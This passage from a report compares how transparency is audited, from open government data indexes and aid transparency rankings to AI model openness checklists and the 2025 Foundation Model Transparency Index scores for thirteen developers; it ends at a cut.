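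The Web Foundation calculated that the share of open datasets would have risen from 7 to 15 per cent if governments had added an open licence to those that already met every other condition. This would have required no new data or files. Licensing alone could not have raised the share further, because the other 85 per cent of datasets failed at least one other condition. Nearly three-quarters of the openly licensed datasets failed some other condition, and an audit that checked only licences would have passed them all.

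Governments were also least open with the data that would have been most awkward for officials. Ten per cent published a fully open budget, but only 3 per cent did so for actual spending, 3 per cent for contracts and 1 per cent for land ownership. A government could do reasonably well on maps and statistics while withholding the records that would help someone trace a corrupt payment, so a single average over all 15 categories is a poor guide to accountability.

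Policies and websites were also poor guides. Of the 115 governments, 79 had an open data portal, a central site for publishing datasets. In those countries, other government bodies published 61 per cent of the most complete datasets outside the portal. An auditor who awarded a point for having a portal would have rewarded something that often had little to do with where the useful data was. Similarly, a company's published safety framework proves that the company made a commitment, but someone still has to look for evidence that the company kept it.

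### The Global Data Barometer and later measures

The Open Knowledge Foundation has since archived its index. In 2022 a new project, the Global Data Barometer, took up similar work on a larger scale. Its first edition covered 109 countries with 39 primary indicators and more than 500 sub-questions, according to The Living Library's *Global Data Barometer*. The indicators and sub-questions covered how countries govern and use data as well as whether they publish it. The Global Data Barometer (2022) report found that some governments shared data without the features or quality checks people needed to use it.

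One example is public procurement, the buying of goods and services by governments. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Global Data Barometer* (2022) reports that 99 of the 109 countries put some procurement data online and that 50 released it in machine-readable form. Only nine published data on the whole process, from planning a purchase to carrying out the contract. The share of countries that publish procurement data is therefore 91 per cent if any data counts, but 8 per cent if the data must cover the whole process. An indicator that measures only whether something is public will tend to produce the larger figure.

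The European results show how a low score can have more than one cause. Access Info's *The State of Data for the Public Good in Europe* gives the region 53 per cent for openness, with budgets and spending at 76 per cent and both land ownership and lobbying at 24. Governments held the land data but charged for it. In many countries the lobbying data did not exist, so there was nothing to withhold. The remedy is different in each case: one government has to drop a fee, and the other has to start keeping records. (The 53 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 7 or 10. It covers one region and appears to be an average of scores, not a count of datasets that met every condition.)

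The Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Report* (2025) is narrower, covering 43 countries with a focus on Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa. The Living Library's *The Global Data Barometer 2nd edition* places the report in what some researchers call a "data winter", in which access to good data shrinks and becomes more unequal. That may be right, but the audits can't confirm it worldwide because the countries and questions have changed too much since 2017 to add a fifth row to the table above.

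*Progress in open data*, published by the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu, reports rising performance across 36 countries in the 2025 Open Data Maturity assessment, the eleventh in the series. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu note that government officials complete the survey themselves and the portal's staff then validate the answers. The assessment has run for more editions than any other measure described here, and it relies more heavily on self-report. Its results may still be right, but self-reported improvement is weaker evidence than improvement in the Barometer would have been.

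### How organisations keep control

Audits record what is missing but don't explain why an organisation with an openness policy discloses so little. In *Openwashing*, Heimstädt (2017) looked for an explanation in the open data programmes of New York, London and Berlin. The public increasingly expects organisations to share internal information, but organisations prefer to control it. Heimstädt found three ways they can meet this expectation while keeping much of their control.

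An organisation can *select* what it discloses, leaving out part of the data or part of the audience. It can *bend* the data, giving the public something while keeping some control over what the information represents. Or it can *orchestrate*, producing new information for a particular audience. Heimstädt derived these categories from the three cities and did not test them on a wider sample, so the study shows that organisations do these things but not how often.

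The audits are well equipped to detect selection because the index and the Barometer both fix the categories in advance, so a government can't make up for a missing spending record by publishing less important data. The index's question about registration catches some attempts to narrow the audience. Bending is much harder to catch. The Open Knowledge Foundation acknowledges that its index does not yet cover data quality, so a dataset with misleading contents could score 100 if the format, licence and date were right. Orchestrated information would score equally well if it had the features on the list.

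A government can also be selective while still following its open data policy, by letting another organisation own the data. McKinney, Montiel and Brandusescu (2018), in *Open Washing*, summarise a conference discussion of Heimstädt's paper and give two examples. Canada's most requested dataset is its postal codes, but the Canadian directive on open government does not apply to Canada Post, a state-owned enterprise. When the United Kingdom privatised the Royal Mail, it did not keep the postcode data as a public dataset.

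The index was designed on the assumption that a government is responsible for publishing key data even if a third party holds it. Postcodes are one of the 15 categories, so a privatised address file counts against the country. A similar question arises when AI developers license training data from other companies or hire outside firms to test a model. An index has to settle in advance whether a developer earns the point when a contract prevents publication, because developers can choose which contracts to sign.

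McKinney and colleagues also report a worry that a government could read the Barometer's published method and "game" a high score. They ask whether auditors could borrow techniques used to detect rigged bids for public contracts, but don't propose any. A secret method would be harder to game, but nobody could check it, and officials acting in good faith could not use it to improve. McKinney and colleagues' more practical suggestion is that governments should routinely state why they have not released a dataset, which would make it harder to withhold one quietly.

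### Whether rankings change behaviour

People who build such measures usually hope to change what they measure, and the best evidence that a ranking can do so comes from foreign aid. The Aid Transparency Index, produced by a small British organisation called Publish What You Fund, scores donors on what they disclose about their spending and projects. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) used data on donors' transparency from 2006 to 2013, before and after the index included them, to test whether inclusion made a difference. They also drew on more than 150 interviews conducted between 2010 and 2017.

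Writing for a general audience in *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, Weaver (2018) explains that the index changed donors' behaviour mainly by influencing senior officials inside the agencies. These officials cared more about their standing among their peers than about money. Regular contact with the index's staff also taught their agencies what good reporting looked like, and the index gave reformers and the legislators who control aid budgets a clear standard to cite. The organisation behind the index had fewer than ten staff and a budget of around £600,000 in 2017.

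The effect was much larger on agencies whose main job is to give aid, such as USAID, than on those for which aid is a sideline, such as the US Department of Defense. This makes sense if reputation drives the change, since the Department of Defense cares little what aid professionals think of it. A ranking of AI developers would presumably work best on companies whose leaders want the respect of the people doing the ranking.

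This study is stronger than a report that scores went up, because it includes a period before the index existed and traces how the change came about inside the agencies. Weaver's summary appeared on the website of Publish What You Fund and ends by congratulating the organisation, but the research behind it was published in an academic journal. The more important limit is that Honig and Weaver measured only whether donors became more transparent, and a donor could publish perfect records of projects that did no good. In a later post, *The promise*, Weaver (2020) praises the index but says it needs more support before it can deliver the real promise of aid transparency, which is better and more accountable aid.

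The evidence is thinner for open government data. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu cite case studies from the United Kingdom, Argentina and Ukraine in which civil servants used the measures to set a baseline and plan improvements. A ranking could also win a minister's support or keep a programme going where no official policy existed. But the Barometer had already published three rankings when its fourth edition found the share of fully open data back at 7 per cent. Over those four editions, Finland fell from 14th place to 20th and Iceland from 13th to 36th. This suggests that a ranking alone can't sustain a reform that politicians have lost interest in. It doesn't prove that the rankings failed, since nobody knows what governments would have done without them.

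The criticisms in the same chapter are more credible because Lämmerhirt had led research for the Global Open Data Index. One is that people who know the target start working towards it. The case studies suggest that officials can confuse publishing datasets with open government in general, and may even have an incentive to reduce other transparency commitments. A government could rise in the rankings by releasing bus timetables while answering fewer requests for ministers' correspondence, and its score would not show the decline.

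Another criticism concerns who chooses the data on the list. The index gave countries credit for publishing the levels of arsenic, nitrates and other contaminants in drinking water. An ethnographic study of water advocates in South-East Asia found that they may have been more interested in how officials managed the water supply, and that people in the region usually distrusted the government's data or thought it was poor. A country could therefore have earned full marks for figures that these advocates didn't want or believe. The study used a small number of interviews, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch is. But any fixed list can have the same problem, and checking the scores more carefully won't reveal it.

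Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu warn against mistaking publication for impact. The Barometer's researchers judged impact from media reports and academic papers that credited open data with some benefit. The European assessment relied on governments' own estimates, and its organisers could easily mistake a collection of success stories for a lasting effect on society. Even by the Barometer's method, the average government in the fourth edition scored only 1.2 out of 10 for open data's effect on its efficiency. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu do not conclude that open data is useless, because its benefits may take longer to appear and researchers struggle to separate them from the effects of other changes at the same time.

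Global rankings may also discourage the countries at the bottom. A poor country with few statisticians faces the same standard as Canada, and critics argue that such rankings mostly benefit governments that already have the means to improve. Defenders reply that a bad score can lead people to demand action. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu do not settle the dispute, and say there is too little research on how governments respond. The equivalent among AI developers would be a small laboratory competing with companies that can afford a disclosure department. The record of the Foundation Model Transparency Index is the place to look for how scoring affects those companies.

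### How far the comparison with companies holds

Much of the method also applies to AI developers. Like governments, they decide what to release and then describe it themselves, so an outside auditor has the same reasons to fix the list of items in advance and to check whether each item has been released instead of relying on a policy that promises it. Having one reviewer check a single item across all developers would also be easier than it was for the index, since there are far fewer frontier developers than countries. However, percentages would mean little with so few developers, because one company's change of policy could move the average by ten points.

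The grounds for demanding disclosure from governments differ from those for companies. The Web Foundation argues that taxpayers have a right to government data because they pay for it. In many countries, freedom of information laws also let citizens request records that the government has not published. A private company's customers have no comparable claim to its training methods, which may be trade secrets that rivals would quickly copy. A score of zero for a national budget is nearly always a failure, but a company's zero might be a failure or a defensible decision. Readers can't tell which from the score unless the developer states its reason, as McKinney and colleagues want governments to do.

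Government data is also much easier to audit than AI safety tests. Every state has a budget, and experts broadly agree on what it should contain, so a reviewer can open the file, look for each ministry's spending and try to load the data into a program. A safety test takes place inside a company, and readers of the published report may not have the version of the model that the company tested, the questions it used or the tools it gave the model. Companies also choose many of their own tests, which makes it difficult to write a fixed list of results that every developer should publish.

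The audits of government data did not establish whether the data was true. A reviewer could confirm that a budget was complete, current and machine-readable without learning whether the ministry spent the money that way. To check the spending itself, countries rely on state auditors, who can demand the accounts and receipts behind the published figures.

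## Component checklists for released models

Two projects check AI models against a list of components set in advance, much as the open data auditors checked for a set list of datasets. The Model Openness Framework, from LF AI & Data, a branch of the Linux Foundation, sorts models into three classes, each with a pass-or-fail test. The European Open Source AI Index gives points for each component and ranks models by their totals. Both mainly cover released models, so neither reveals much about a developer that keeps everything on its own servers.

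### The Model Openness Framework

People who call a model open may mean that the developer released a lot, or that it put few conditions on what it released. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) uses separate words for these. "Completeness" is how many components the developer released, and "openness" is whether each component has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights released alone under Apache 2.0 are open but far from complete. If a developer releases every component under a research-only licence, the release is complete but not open.

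LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) defines the classes. Class III is the lowest, and each higher class includes everything in the class below it.

| Class | What the developer must release | What outsiders should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| III: Open Model | Code for the model's architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use the model, fine-tune it, build products |
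| II: Open Tooling Model | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, supporting software | Understand the training, check benchmark claims |
| I: Open Science Model | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the datasets, the code that processed them, and snapshots of the weights from key stages of training, with logs | Audit the whole process, build a similar model |

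The full list has 17 components, two of them optional. The data card, for example, gives summary statistics and other details about a dataset. Even in Class III, developers must publish the raw outputs of their evaluations, and a developer that wrote its own benchmark must publish it in full.

Every component also needs an open licence suited to its type: an OSI-approved licence for code, an open data licence for data, and an open content licence for documents. The framework treats weights as data, so it recommends a data licence for them. In practice, a component with an open licence of the wrong type still passes, with a warning. Otherwise, most models that people call open would fail because their weights are under Apache 2.0.

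The datasets are a larger exception. Developers must provide their training data to reach Class I, the highest class, but the specification accepts any licence or none, so the data can include text that nobody has permission to reuse. This exception is sensible, but two other sources cast doubt on it. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a set of slides by one of the framework's designers, lists an open licence as mandatory for every component. The written rules for the framework's online tool treat unlicensed material as not open and make no exception for data.

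LF AI & Data's *Model Openness Tool*, which it launched as a "self-service score", is a web form where anyone, including the developer, can record a release's components, their locations and their licences. The software then uses these entries to determine the release's class. To get a model listed, the person submits the record on GitHub as a proposed change to the project's files, and anyone can propose corrections in the same way. Maintainers must accept each change, but the tool's instructions describe no check that the files exist, that the code runs or that a dataset matches its description. The reliability of a class therefore depends on the person who filled in the form, who may well work for the developer and want the badge that comes with it.

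### The European Open Source AI Index

The index began as Opening Up ChatGPT, a survey of chat models that researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands launched in July 2023. According to Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), it was the first of its kind and soon covered more than 50 models. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, extended the method to 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open. They graded each system on 14 dimensions in three groups:

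- Availability: the source code, the data and weights of the base model (the product of the main round of training), and the data and weights of the final model after further tuning
- Documentation: comments and guides for the code, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet
- Access: a packaged software release, an API and the licence

Each dimension gets a grade of open, partial or closed. For the peer-reviewed paper dimension, "open" requires papers that cover the data, the training and the tuning, while "partial" requires papers on only parts of the system. Every grade must link to public evidence, usually the developer's own documentation, preprint or code, and the researchers used no information from third parties. Anyone can propose a grade, and an expert reviews it before publication. The ranking adds up the grades, counting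 open as 1 point, partial as 0.5 and closed as 0, and weights every dimension equally.

In 2024, AmberChat, BloomZ and Ai2's first OLMo model led the ranking. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with little beyond their weights, and models from Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral were all in the lower ranks. Most models in the lower half had only vague descriptions of their data. For Llama 2, Meta disclosed only that it used "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. Peer-reviewed papers had nearly disappeared, and companies instead announced models in blog posts with flattering tables of test results.

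Image generators showed why access to training data matters. Stable Diffusion was the only one open enough for outsiders to examine. Audits of open image datasets such as LAION found pornography, misogyny and harmful stereotypes. OpenAI's DALL-E may have had the same problems in its data, but outsiders had no way to check.

The European Open Source AI Index of 27 August 2026 has 123 entries. Its team now grades twelve features, having dropped the software package and the API. The entries appear to be listed in order of openness, starting with YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, the Swiss model Apertus, BLOOMZ and Ai2's OLMo 3. Universities, nonprofits and research collaborations made these four. OpenAI's gpt-oss is 61st, and Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, is last.

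These ranks are less precise than they look, because twelve features scored in half points allow only 25 different totals, so many of the 123 entries must be tied. Mistral Large 3 is 96th, in the middle of a run of twelve models listed in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests a twelve-way tie. Small changes in rank near the top mean just as little. OLMo 2 was first on the European Open Source AI Index in July 2025, and its successor is fourth, but this does not mean that Ai2 has become more secretive.

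Equal weights also produce some odd results. A developer gains two points for posting a thorough paper and getting it through peer review, the same as for releasing all its training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest giving data more weight where it matters most. They also predict that companies will lobby to give the most weight to the dimensions that are easiest to satisfy. According to the European Open Source AI Index, a later index for music models borrowed their method and separates essential features from desirable ones.

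### OLMo 3 and Mistral Large 3

Ai2 and the French company Mistral each released a large model under Apache 2.0 near the end of 2025, so a test of the licence alone would treat the two alike. The table shows the findings for each item from the European Open Source AI Index's April 2026 entries, *OLMo* and *Mistral Large 3*, next to the class for which the Model Openness Framework requires that item.

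| Item | Framework class | OLMo 3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, base and final | III (final only) | Released | Released |
| Preprint or technical report | III | Detailed | None found |
| Model card | III | Overview with links to full details | Mostly about running the model |
| Datasheet or data card | III | Well documented | None |
| Training code | II | Released and documented | None found |
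| Training data, base and final | I | Released | No information |
| Peer-reviewed paper | Not required | One, from 2025 | None |
| Hardware used | Not required | Documented | None found |
| Licence for the weights | Open licence, all classes | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Under the 2024 scoring rule, Mistral Large 3 would earn at most about 3.5 points out of 12: two for weights, one for the licence and half a point for the model card. The licence point is doubtful because that criterion also covers the licensing of the data and training code, and Mistral released neither. OLMo 3 has favourable evidence under all twelve headings.

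Mistral Large 3 does worse under the framework. It has no technical report or data card, so it fails Class III and gets no class. The same release would probably qualify as Open Weights AI under the G7 labels, which don't require either document. People who want to run or fine-tune the model can already do what Class III is supposed to allow, so the missing class reflects gaps in the documentation more than limits on what users can do with the weights.

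OLMo 3 meets the most demanding conditions of Class I. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an announcement by the model's makers, lists the full training data, code, intermediate snapshots, training logs and a detailed report. InfoQ (2025) reports permissive licences for the models, datasets and training materials. OLMo 3 is likely, but not certain, to qualify formally for Class I, which also requires smaller items that the European index doesn't record, such as raw evaluation outputs.

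Mistral's omissions are deliberate. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's policy, "We do not communicate on our training datasets", and its statement that the training logic is also proprietary. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* nonetheless called the model "fully open source" because of its licence.

On 2 December 2025, the day Mistral Large 3 was released, Liesenfeld wrote for the European Open Source AI Index that Mistral was open-washing by treating "open-weight" and "open-source" as the same thing. He added that Mistral had recently signed a letter from the Open Source Initiative in favour of open data. His criticism of the label is fair under any of the definitions that require training code. But he also argued that true performance evaluation is impossible without documented data, which goes too far.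 Anyone with enough computers can download the model and measure how well it answers questions, although they can't check whether its training data contained those questions, as they could with OLMo 3.

This comparison provides little evidence of which model is more capable. The European Open Source AI Index separately sorts models into broad performance tiers. In its April entries, Mistral Large 3 is in the top tier and OLMo 3 is in the one below.

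### Where the checklists disagree

OLMo 3 and Mistral Large 3 are easy to classify because OLMo 3's developer released nearly everything and Mistral Large 3's released little beyond the weights. The checklists give conflicting results for the research model BLOOM, whose developers documented it exceptionally well but released the weights under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. White and colleagues would call BLOOM "source-available" rather than open, because a restrictive licence on the weights disqualifies a model from all their openness classes. However, the European index ranks BLOOMZ, which is based on BLOOM, third of 123.

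Some of this disagreement comes from different views of what licences are for. In 2024, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accepted licences with responsible-use clauses as an alternative to OSI-approved ones, and thought they might suit riskier systems better. The index's licence question now covers only OSI-approved licences. But a restrictive licence lowers a model's score by at most one point out of twelve, so a well-documented model stays near the top. The index is therefore more useful to someone who wants to study BLOOMZ, while the framework is more useful to a company that wants to build a product on it.

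A model's class can also obscure the fact that only one item is missing. Suppose a developer releases everything in Class I, including all the training data, except its evaluation code. Class II also requires that code, so the model drops to Class III, the same class as a model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. The tool's detailed record would still list the datasets, but the class and the badge would not show that they were released. An additive score would fall only slightly, and in this case it would better reflect what outsiders can examine.

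The classification of models between these extremes, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, depends more on how the assessor reads the rules. The framework's tool lets data information in the model card replace a separate data card, and the specification recommends, but does not require, several details for the card. One assessor filling in the form for gpt-oss might decide that the model card's three sentences on the main training data are enough for Class III, while another might leave the box empty and give the model no class.

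The analysis firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a third checklist on 1 December 2025, which ranked models in a different order from the other two. No model had the maximum score at launch. According to Ai2 (2025), its OLMo 3 32B Think scored highest. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives three points for downloadable weights and two for closed weights with an API, a small difference for someone who wants to inspect the weights. The European index no longer includes the API among its features.

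### Errors in the entries

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not report how often two people grading the same model agree. Many of the questions depend on whether a developer has documented something "comprehensively", and graders are unlikely to all interpret that word the same way. Under the European Open Source AI Index's *Contribution Guidelines*, contributors should cover every dimension and link their sources, and the maintainers may request changes. This review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement, because the reviewer has already seen the contributor's grade and evidence. To measure agreement, two people would need to grade the same sample of models separately and then compare their grades.

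In the December 2025 version of the European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3*, several links led to pages about Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023. The entry gave Mistral partial credit for a preprint about the older model and quoted a remark about that model's tuning data. By April 2026 the index's team had replaced most of this material. The written findings changed for six of the twelve features that appear in both versions: final-model data, training code, code documentation, hardware, preprint and model card.

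The April version had errors of its own. As evidence of Mistral's model card, it linked to a model from MiniMax, a different company. It also recorded no information about hardware, although The Decoder had reported Mistral's statement that it trained the model on about 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. That count is partial information, though the index asks for comprehensive documentation. The OLMo 3 entry also has a problem, since its source for the hardware is a 2024 paper that predates the model.

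These slips probably don't affect the broad contrast between the two models, because no plausible correction would give Mistral credit for data it refuses to discuss. They matter more for comparisons over time. An earlier model, Mistral Large 2411, ranked 42nd of 99 in July 2025, while its successor ranked 96th of 123. Stricter checking and the removal of the package and API features may each explain part of the drop, rather than any change in what Mistral released. Artificial Analysis has a useful rule to prevent old evidence from being reused for an update. It counts only disclosures explicitly about the new release, though a developer may declare which parts have stayed the same.

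Public evidence links are the European index's best safeguard against errors. An outsider can follow them, find the MiniMax page and propose a correction. A developer that disagrees with its grade can do the same. If the index had published only totals, nobody would have known that half of an entry needed rewriting.

### Rebuilding a model

Neither checklist verifies that the released data is the data the developer used. The European raters look for a dataset and its documentation, so a developer that posted a cleaned-up substitute could get full marks. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that on training data "we are only scraping the surface", partly because developers combine and edit huge datasets in ways that are hard to retrace. The framework's tool relies on the answers entered by the person filling in the form.

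The only direct test of completeness is to try to rebuild the model. An outsider would download the data, process it with the published code, train a new model with the published settings and compare it with the original. This would quickly expose gaps that a reader of the documentation would miss, such as an unlisted filter or a missing software version. Neither checklist requires anyone to attempt this or has a field to record whether anyone has. A top grade therefore means that the assessors found the materials, but not necessarily that the materials are enough to rebuild the model.

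It is also hard to tell whether a rebuild has succeeded. No rebuild will match the original weights exactly, so Class I guarantees only "reproduction of a similar model", and neither the specification nor the Open Source AI Definition sets a threshold for similarity. Volunteers helping to write that definition drew up a checklist from the framework's component list, but the Open Source Initiative calls the checklist a learning tool and not "an operating manual to evaluate Open Source AI".

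The snapshots and logs in Class I allow a partial test that takes less compute than a full rebuild. An outsider could start from one snapshot, continue training on the next portion of the published data, and compare the results with the developer's logs and the next snapshot. A large mismatch would suggest that something is missing or that the developer used different data. A close match would support the release only for that stretch of training, and the test could easily miss a few altered documents. A full rebuild would have the same limit, since a rebuilt model can behave much like the original even if their training data differed.

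The experiment in which researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data was a step in this direction, because it required released parts that worked together. Ordinary users can try something simpler with OlmoTrace, a tool that came with Olmo 3 and links a model's answers to passages in its training data. Mistral's users can't do this. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried the tool and found that the documents it returned were irrelevant. That is only one person's trial, but it suggests that having the data doesn't make it easy to explain a particular answer.

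### Safety tests and company decisions

Both checklists leave safety almost entirely to the developer. The framework requires evaluation results, but the tests "can evaluate any factor", so scores in mathematics and coding would be enough. It recommends, but does not require, that the model card cover risks and how the developer reduced them. The rule about publishing custom benchmarks in full could discourage safety reporting, because a developer that wrote its own questions about biological weapons would have to release them with the results or leave the test out.

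The European index scores whether the model card covers evaluation, but has no separate feature for safety. Its 2024 version for image generators came closest, with a question on whether developers had documented their watermarks and their filters for users' requests. A developer could earn full marks on this question by disclosing that it had no watermark, because the question measured only disclosure.

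Neither list includes company governance. LF AI & Data covers safety and accountability in a separate guide, the Responsible Generative AI Framework, which does not affect a model's class.

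## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about how they build, test, sell and police their main foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. Unlike the component checklists, it can grade a company that offers only a chat page. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT launched the index in October 2023 and published further editions in May 2024 and December 2025.

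*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the December results, which appear to be the latest. The project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), listed no newer edition in July 2026. A journal published the paper in 2026, so scores credited to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) are the same.

### What the indicators ask

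Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, who can examine it, and how the company tested its abilities and risks. The other 36 concern who uses the model, under which rules, and how the company responds when something goes wrong.

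Releasing the weights, publishing terms of use, and keeping a public log of changes to the model each earn one point. All 13 companies in the 2025 edition earned the last two points.

The index covers safety and governance, which the licence tests and checklists mostly leave out. Some indicators cover whether the company tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, whether outsiders could repeat those tests, who outside the company ran any tests, and what level of risk the company would consider too high. Others cover whistleblower protection, promises to governments, and how the company reports security incidents and misuse.

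Many of these points depend only on whether something exists. A company can earn the point for oversight if an internal or external body reviews the model before deployment. No indicator covers what that body concluded or whether an executive overruled it.

### How the team awards a point

The team publishes a report on each company with the evidence, the score and usually a reason. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* covers R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released with its weights in January 2025. Three consecutive indicators concern the methods the developer used to process its training data, the purpose of each method, and how the developer carried it out.

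The report cites the same paragraph of DeepSeek's policy for all three. In it, DeepSeek says it filters out personal information, hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement, and uses algorithms and human reviewers to reduce bias. The team awarded the points for methods and purposes because the paragraph made both clear in general terms, but it withheld the point for how DeepSeek carried out the methods. The paragraph doesn't explain how any filter works or how much text it removed.

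DeepSeek's point for methods was generous. The rule requires "all of the methods", and the team's sample answer lists six steps, including removing duplicates and any questions that appear in the tests used to grade the model. DeepSeek's paragraph mentions neither of these. It earned two points, though it tells an outsider little more than that the filters exist.

A company can also earn some points without disclosing the information. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the restriction. The auditors of open government data did the opposite, counting missing data against a country even if a third party owned the data.

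Two members of the team score every indicator separately and then resolve any disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 scores, up from about 85 per cent in both earlier editions. Two people guessing at random, but saying yes as often as the real scorers, would agree only a little over half the time, so the scoring is fairly consistent. Agreement between scorers doesn't show that the companies' statements are true, since both read the same statements.

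### Who supplies the evidence

In 2023 the team searched for public information itself. For the second edition, it asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*). In 2025 it asked 23 companies, and only seven agreed.

The team then wrote reports for six important companies that had not submitted one. The ten others it had contacted, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, have no score. One company replied that it does not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A company that declined could go unscored, like Microsoft, or be scored anyway, like xAI, which received one of the two lowest scores.

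For the six reports it wrote, the team also used an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4, to search each company's own sites and documents. For the average company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators, but on eight it missed information that the human searchers had found. It did best on policies scattered across many web pages and worst on technical details that required closely reading a few long papers. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people reviewed every finding and set every score. Anthropic was one of the six companies, which made this review more important. The agent's extra findings also cast some doubt on the 2023 edition, which relied on human searchers alone and probably gave some zeros for public information that nobody had found.

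All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and could contest them. On average they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 19 indicators and gained almost ten points, about a quarter of the final average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Some of these gains came from correcting the team's mistakes and others from new information, but the published average doesn't separate the two.

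Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left it to the team averaged 25. A company that writes its own report can disclose facts that no search would have found, such as an organisation chart. More secretive companies may also be more likely to decline. To test this second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something public, such as its weights or a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these and the others 3.5, so greater openness explains some of the gap, and writing the report probably explains much of the rest.

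### The 2025 scores

Stanford CRFM (2025) lists the reports and the model scored for each company. The table also includes the companies' earlier scores, most of which were for older models.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | Weights released | Wrote its own report in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Yes | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Yes | – | 56 | 72 |
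| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | Yes | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | No | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Yes | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Yes | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Yes | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | No | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Yes | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | No | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | No | – | 55 | 18 |
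| Midjourney | V7 | No | No | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | No | – | – | 14 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | | | | **37** | **58** | **41** |

The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for assurances about training data and risks before they build on a model. This cannot fully explain their higher scores, because Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

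Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The scores fit that explanation, but five companies are too few to test it.

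Developers that released their weights averaged 50 and the others 35, but IBM and AI21 account for the entire gap. They averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. The median for developers that released weights was 32, below the median of 37 for those that did not. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question. Wan and colleagues take the wide range of scores as evidence that secrecy is mostly a choice. That is partly right, but neither IBM nor Writer was building at the frontier, where rivals would pay much closer attention to the details. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. IBM and Google both have partnerships with the Stanford institute that houses the index. The team states that this did not affect the scores, and outsiders can check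 the published reports.

### What companies withhold

Companies disclosed least about their training data. They averaged 15 per cent on five indicators about its properties, and eight of the 13 scored zero, disclosing neither the amount of data nor its mix of languages and subjects. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, though journalists have reported many licensing deals.

The average score for disclosure about computing power was 26 per cent. Nine companies disclosed whose computers they used, but only IBM and Writer said how much computation, energy and water they used. Ten companies disclosed none of the main facts about environmental impact. According to estimates by the research group Epoch, the models that probably took the most computation belong to the companies that disclose the least about it.

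Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

Companies published less about risks. AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release. Five companies named the outside parties they hired to assess risks. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well their safeguards worked, but no company made those tests repeatable.

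Only IBM released enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests. The results in its report cover subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and leaks of personal information, and publishing test questions on these does little harm. But a company that keeps its questions about biological weapons private loses the index's point for repeatable risk tests. The Model Openness Framework has the same drawback.

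Seven companies published the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high, and eight described how they protect their model weights from theft. AI21, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organise the teams that build and deploy their models. Companies scored an average of 25 per cent on usage data and 29 per cent on their models' impact, and none gave detailed figures for how much people use its main model. Anthropic has gone further than most on usage data, with a study of a million consumer conversations.

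### Whether transparency fell

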